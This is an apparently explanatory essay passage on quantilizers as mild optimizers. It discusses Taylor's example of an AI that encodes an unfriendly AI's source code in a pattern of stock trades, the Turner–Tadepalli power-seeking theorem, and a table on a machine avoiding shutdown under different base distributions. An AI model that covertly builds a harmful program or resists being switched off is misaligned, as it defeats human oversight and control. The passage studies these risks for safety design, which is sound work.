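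Taylor's stock-trading example shows how badly misplaced that confidence could be. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and the base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half. Unknown to the AI's builders, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1. After a million minutes, or nearly two years, that computer runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of an unfriendly AI, the computer will run the unfriendly AI.

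No single trade is more than twice as likely as it was under the base distribution. This would make the AI at most twice as harmful as random trading if costs added up across trades, but here all the harm comes from the pattern of trades. Random trading would produce that particular file with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, and this AI produces it every time.

Taylor noted that an agent that quantilizes each trade independently wouldn't spell out a dangerous program in this way. If it ranks buying and selling by that minute's profit, the file will follow the share price and would contain such a program only by a very unlikely coincidence. This is less reassuring if the agent ranks each trade by its effect on some distant goal. If it expected to complete the file, and expected the program to serve that goal, it would always rank the trade that correctly continues the program higher.

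Independent quantilizing therefore seems safe in most cases, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Taylor left open whether some condition on costs would allow independent quantilizing while still ruling out the hidden program. The limit on m partly does this, since the program depends on a million trades at once, but a designer would have to assume the limit without being able to test it.

### A base distribution that already does the harm

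The guarantee also gives little protection if the base distribution γ is dangerous. A uniform distribution is an obvious choice for a designer without human data, but Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, mentioned earlier, shows that a quantilizer using one still tends to choose options that keep more outcomes reachable.

The proof works by swapping utilities. In the Pac-Man example, if an arrangement makes the quantilizer more likely to die than to survive, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it as likely to get the cherry as it was to die before. This is because the cherry takes death's place in the ranking and a uniform base gives both the same probability. Swapping death with the apple works the same way, so every arrangement that favours death has two partners that favour survival.

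The tendency comes from the number of outcomes and doesn't depend on how selective the agent is. Averaged over all the rearrangements, the quantilizer survives two thirds of the time at every q, as often as an agent that picks an outcome at random. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same tendency for agents that *minimize* utility.

This is consistent with the 1/q bound, and no assumption of the theorem has failed. If staying alive is the event people want to limit, its base probability ε is already 2/3. Because this base rate is so high, the bound of ε/q is at least 1 for any q up to 2/3 and rules out nothing.

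A base distribution drawn from people can behave very differently. Suppose a machine can accept being switched off or stay on in one of two ways, and that people in its position would accept 98% of the time and choose each way of staying on 1% of the time. The three outcomes can be ranked by utility in six ways.

| Base distribution | q | Orders in which the machine is more likely to stay on | Highest probability of staying on |
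|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/3 | 4 of 6 | 1 |
| Human, 98% accept | 0.1 | 0 of 6 | 0.2 |
| Human, 98% accept | 0.01 | 4 of 6 | 1 |

With the human base distribution and q = 0.1, the machine stays on at most a fifth of the time, whatever its utility function. At q = 0.01 it could stay on every time, because each way of staying on has enough base probability to fill the top fraction by itself.

The proof doesn't cover the human case, because swapping two outcomes' utilities no longer swaps their probabilities if γ gives the outcomes different probabilities. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that their result extends to base distributions that make every option in the larger set at least as probable as every option in the smaller one. The human distribution here instead makes the options in the larger set less probable.

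Turner has argued elsewhere that alignment is hard in the expected utility framework because any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of plans is easy to redirect toward seeking power, not because agents maximize too hard. If so, milder optimization would not address the difficulty. But a quantilizer with a human base distribution also depends on what people do. Its protection comes from that distribution, γ, and the mildness helps only by leaving γ some influence over which plan is chosen.

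The theorem is also weaker evidence of danger than it may sound. It counts rearrangements of utilities, which may have little to do with the goals designers would give a machine, and it counts merely staying alive as seeking power. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that theorems of this type don't support the strong form of this claim that arguments about existential risk rely on. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove that anyone will build an unaligned AI that seeks power. But a designer choosing γ doesn't need the strong form to draw the fairly modest lesson that giving every option equal weight is not a neutral or cautious choice.

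Human behaviour isn't necessarily a safe base distribution. People lie, compete for influence and resist losing their jobs, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make any behaviour with a base probability of 1% certain. A language model trained on human writing has a similar problem. In an online discussion of using quantilizers with such models, one participant expected dangers already present in the training distribution to matter more than the statistical trade-off between safety and selection. On that view, a quantilizer is safer than a system that searches for plans from scratch, provided the distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering.

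### When the human is too predictable

A base distribution γ can also be too narrow. In another online exchange, a reader asked where γ would come from if developers trained a machine-learning system to predict a person. A very good predictor might assign nearly all the probability to one action. A poor one would give other actions some probability, but those probabilities would reflect the algorithm's quirks more than the person.

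Suppose the predictor gives an action X a probability of 99.9%. Even if X is the worst option, a 0.1-quantilizer takes it at least 99% of the time, because all the other actions together make up only 1% of the top tenth. The cost guarantee holds, and actual costs will usually be close to the human's, but the agent achieves hardly more utility than an imitator would.

Lowering q to 0.001 would let the agent avoid X entirely, but it would then draw only from the remaining 0.1%. If those actions are the predictor's mistakes, nobody has reason to trust them. The bound still applies to the predictor's own distribution, but people estimated k from the human's record, and the human may never have taken any of these actions.

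The reply was that the person could have chosen many other plans, and didn't mostly because those plans hadn't come to mind. Developers could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the predicted actions. If the person is choosing from a list, developers could shuffle the list or present it differently. For a decision in the physical world, they could ask what the person would do if the room were slightly warmer or colder, or if some random words had just come to mind. Each prediction might be nearly certain, but together the predictions would form a distribution with some spread.

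This changes what people need to trust, because the person's good record comes from ordinary conditions and some variations make decisions worse. The reply's example was changing the room's temperature when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Shuffling a list is probably harmless, but it may only produce variety among options the person considers about equally good, which leaves a quantilizer little to gain. Stranger prompts would produce more unusual plans, some perhaps much better, but the person's ordinary record would be weaker evidence of what those plans cost. The reply acknowledged that all of these methods have problems in the worst case, and suggested choosing different ones for different kinds of task.
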